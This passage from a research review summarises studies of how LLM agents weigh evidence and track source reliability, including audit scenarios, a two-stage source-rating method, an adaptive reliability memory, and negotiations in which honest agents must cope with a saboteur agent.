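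In the 15 scenarios of this kind, the best first choice cost a little more at first but saved more later. Sol chose correctly in all of them, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Sonnet was willing to pay for information when the scenario labelled it as an audit. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it bought the worthwhile audit every time but never chose the delegation that would have given it information.

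### Reacting to evidence and acting well on it

Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories and asked for one decision after each history. The best choice differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in the other five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice in all 31 pairs and kept it in all five, but they did not always choose correctly.

In one pair of cases, a partner had worked under a default contract. The best choice was to keep that contract if the partner had succeeded and switch to a more expensive, performance-based one if it had failed. Gemini and Sonnet switched to the performance-based contract after a success and bought a guaranteed result after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they paid for too much protection in both cases. A researcher who checked only whether their caution rose after a failure would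 have judged them well calibrated.

Telling the models the exact probability that each partner was good did little to improve their decisions. The researchers reran 24 scenarios with the same history and added this probability. Luna corrected four wrong decisions and made three new mistakes, while Haiku corrected six and made five. Some of these changes may be chance, since each model went through each scenario only once.

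These scenarios are easier than most real work in one respect, because the models knew every probability and cost. An agent choosing between two coding assistants has to estimate how often updates change them and how much a bug will cost. The scenarios also ended after three decisions, so they cannot show how trust develops over hundreds of tasks.

### Choosing a source by its record

An agent may know which sources have usually been right even when it cannot tell whether a particular answer is right. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea. A model first sees how several other models answered five earlier questions and summarises how reliable each model is. It then receives its summary, a new question and the other models' new answers. Because it writes the summary before it sees the new answers, it cannot rate a source highly just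 because that source's new answer sounds convincing.

Without this separation, models often ignore such histories. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer mathematics questions after seeing two sources, one always right and one always wrong. When the sources swapped roles for the test question, the model's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had not been relying much on their records. But when both sources were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, so it had not been checking their answers very well either.

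The two-stage method made models use the record. In one test of 90 questions from a broad knowledge benchmark, one of four sources was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 85.6% right alone, 84.4% when it saw the four answers without any history, and 96.7% with the two-stage method.

Zhou and colleagues then made the source with the perfect record give a wrong answer to the new question. Gemini's accuracy fell to 46.7%, far below its accuracy alone. GPT-5-mini's fell less, from 85.6% to 81.1%, possibly because it relied more on its own judgement of the answers. Zhou and colleagues take Gemini's fall as evidence that their method works, because it shows that the model was using the record. But they warn that agents may rely too much on a source that later fails or falls under an attacker's control.

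Giving more weight to recent results would not have prevented these mistakes, just as it cannot help a buyer spot a dishonest seller before his first fraud. The model could have avoided them only by checking the answer itself.

An agent also needs some knowledge of a subject to judge who has been right about it. The example history that Zhou and colleagues published doesn't mark which past answers were correct. Gemini identified the reliable source for about 98% of the general questions, but two small Qwen models did so for only 40% to 53% of the graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 25%. The science test had only 40 questions, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

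### Reliability scores that change with results

If a source's performance changes for more than one answer, an agent can detect the change by updating its record after every result. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, designed a memory that does this for each source and kind of task. When tasks of the same kind follow one another, the score changes by the rule

new score = γ × old score + η × c,

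where *c* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, γ is a forgetting factor, and η sets how much one result counts. Results from related tasks count too, in proportion to the square of their similarity. If two tasks have a similarity of 0.5, a result on one counts a quarter as much towards the score for the other.

Feng and colleagues tested the memory on 2,685 tasks in mathematics, programming and answering questions from documents. A central model chose among the answers of three sources, and the researchers changed which source was reliable. In the version with the largest change, the memory raised the accuracy of the smallest central model from 46.2% to 71.1%. Without the memory, that model chose the same source most of the time, regardless of the source's results.

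When the evidence was split evenly between the old and new patterns of reliability, the memory lowered accuracy for four of the five central models by about two to four percentage points. Feng and colleagues say the memory correctly recorded evidence that was ambiguous. They may be right, but an agent that relies on such scores needs to know when they are too uncertain to follow.

On six other benchmarks, choosing a source by its stored score gave 60.7% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for always using the best single source. Choosing the best source for each part of the benchmarks in hindsight would have given 60.8%, so the stored scores provided nearly all the benefit of choosing sources that way. However, the benefit was small, and the central models were all small Qwen models.

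The scores also depend on feedback about whether each answer was right. In Feng and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose as the share of tasks with feedback increased from 5% to 100%.

### Knowing whom to distrust was not enough

The negotiation experiment by Sarker and colleagues, described earlier as a test of forgetting factors, also shows that accurate trust can fail to improve decisions. Four honest agents and a saboteur had to agree on five issues, each with four options, and a deal needed four votes within 15 rounds. Every negotiation had at least one possible deal that would have satisfied all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur's vote. The researchers ran the series of 20 negotiations ten times in each condition.

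In the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth negotiation. But when they received their scores without advice on how to use them, they did not reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. Between 47% and 64.5% of the negotiations still failed.

Many negotiations failed by one vote. Two of the honest agents in the main setting had instructions to bargain hard, and one of them would often reject an acceptable deal to hold out for a better one. The saboteur also voted against the deal, and the two votes were enough to block it. This pattern accounted for around 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with trust scores. The honest agent that blocked the deal had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's vote made its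 own decisive.

Advice on how to use trust scores helped one of the two models that Sarker and colleagues studied most closely. In a second setting, with only one hard bargainer, Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached agreement in 45.5% of negotiations without trust scores and 68.5% with scores and advice. The advice helped even when it could not make the scores more accurate. When the researchers added it to scores that agents had formed without it, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had calculated the scores.

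The advice helped little without real information about the other agents. When the researchers fixed every trust score at 0.5 and gave the same advice, Grok agents agreed in only 49% of negotiations. Agents therefore needed both an accurate view of their partners and a way to use it in their decisions. In the main setting, Grok's gains from advice on the same scores were smaller and could have been due to chance. The advice made no reliable difference for Gemini in either setting.

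Distrust could also make agents worse at judging an offer. When an offer met an agent's own minimum, agents accepted it 9 to 40 percentage points less often if they distrusted the proposer than if they trusted it. An agent may have good reason to hold out for more, but a deal with visible, binding terms is worth the same whoever proposed it.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini and Grok partly because those models had room to improve. Reasoning versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini reached agreement in about 95% of negotiations without trust scores, so an operator might gain more by switching models than by adding them.
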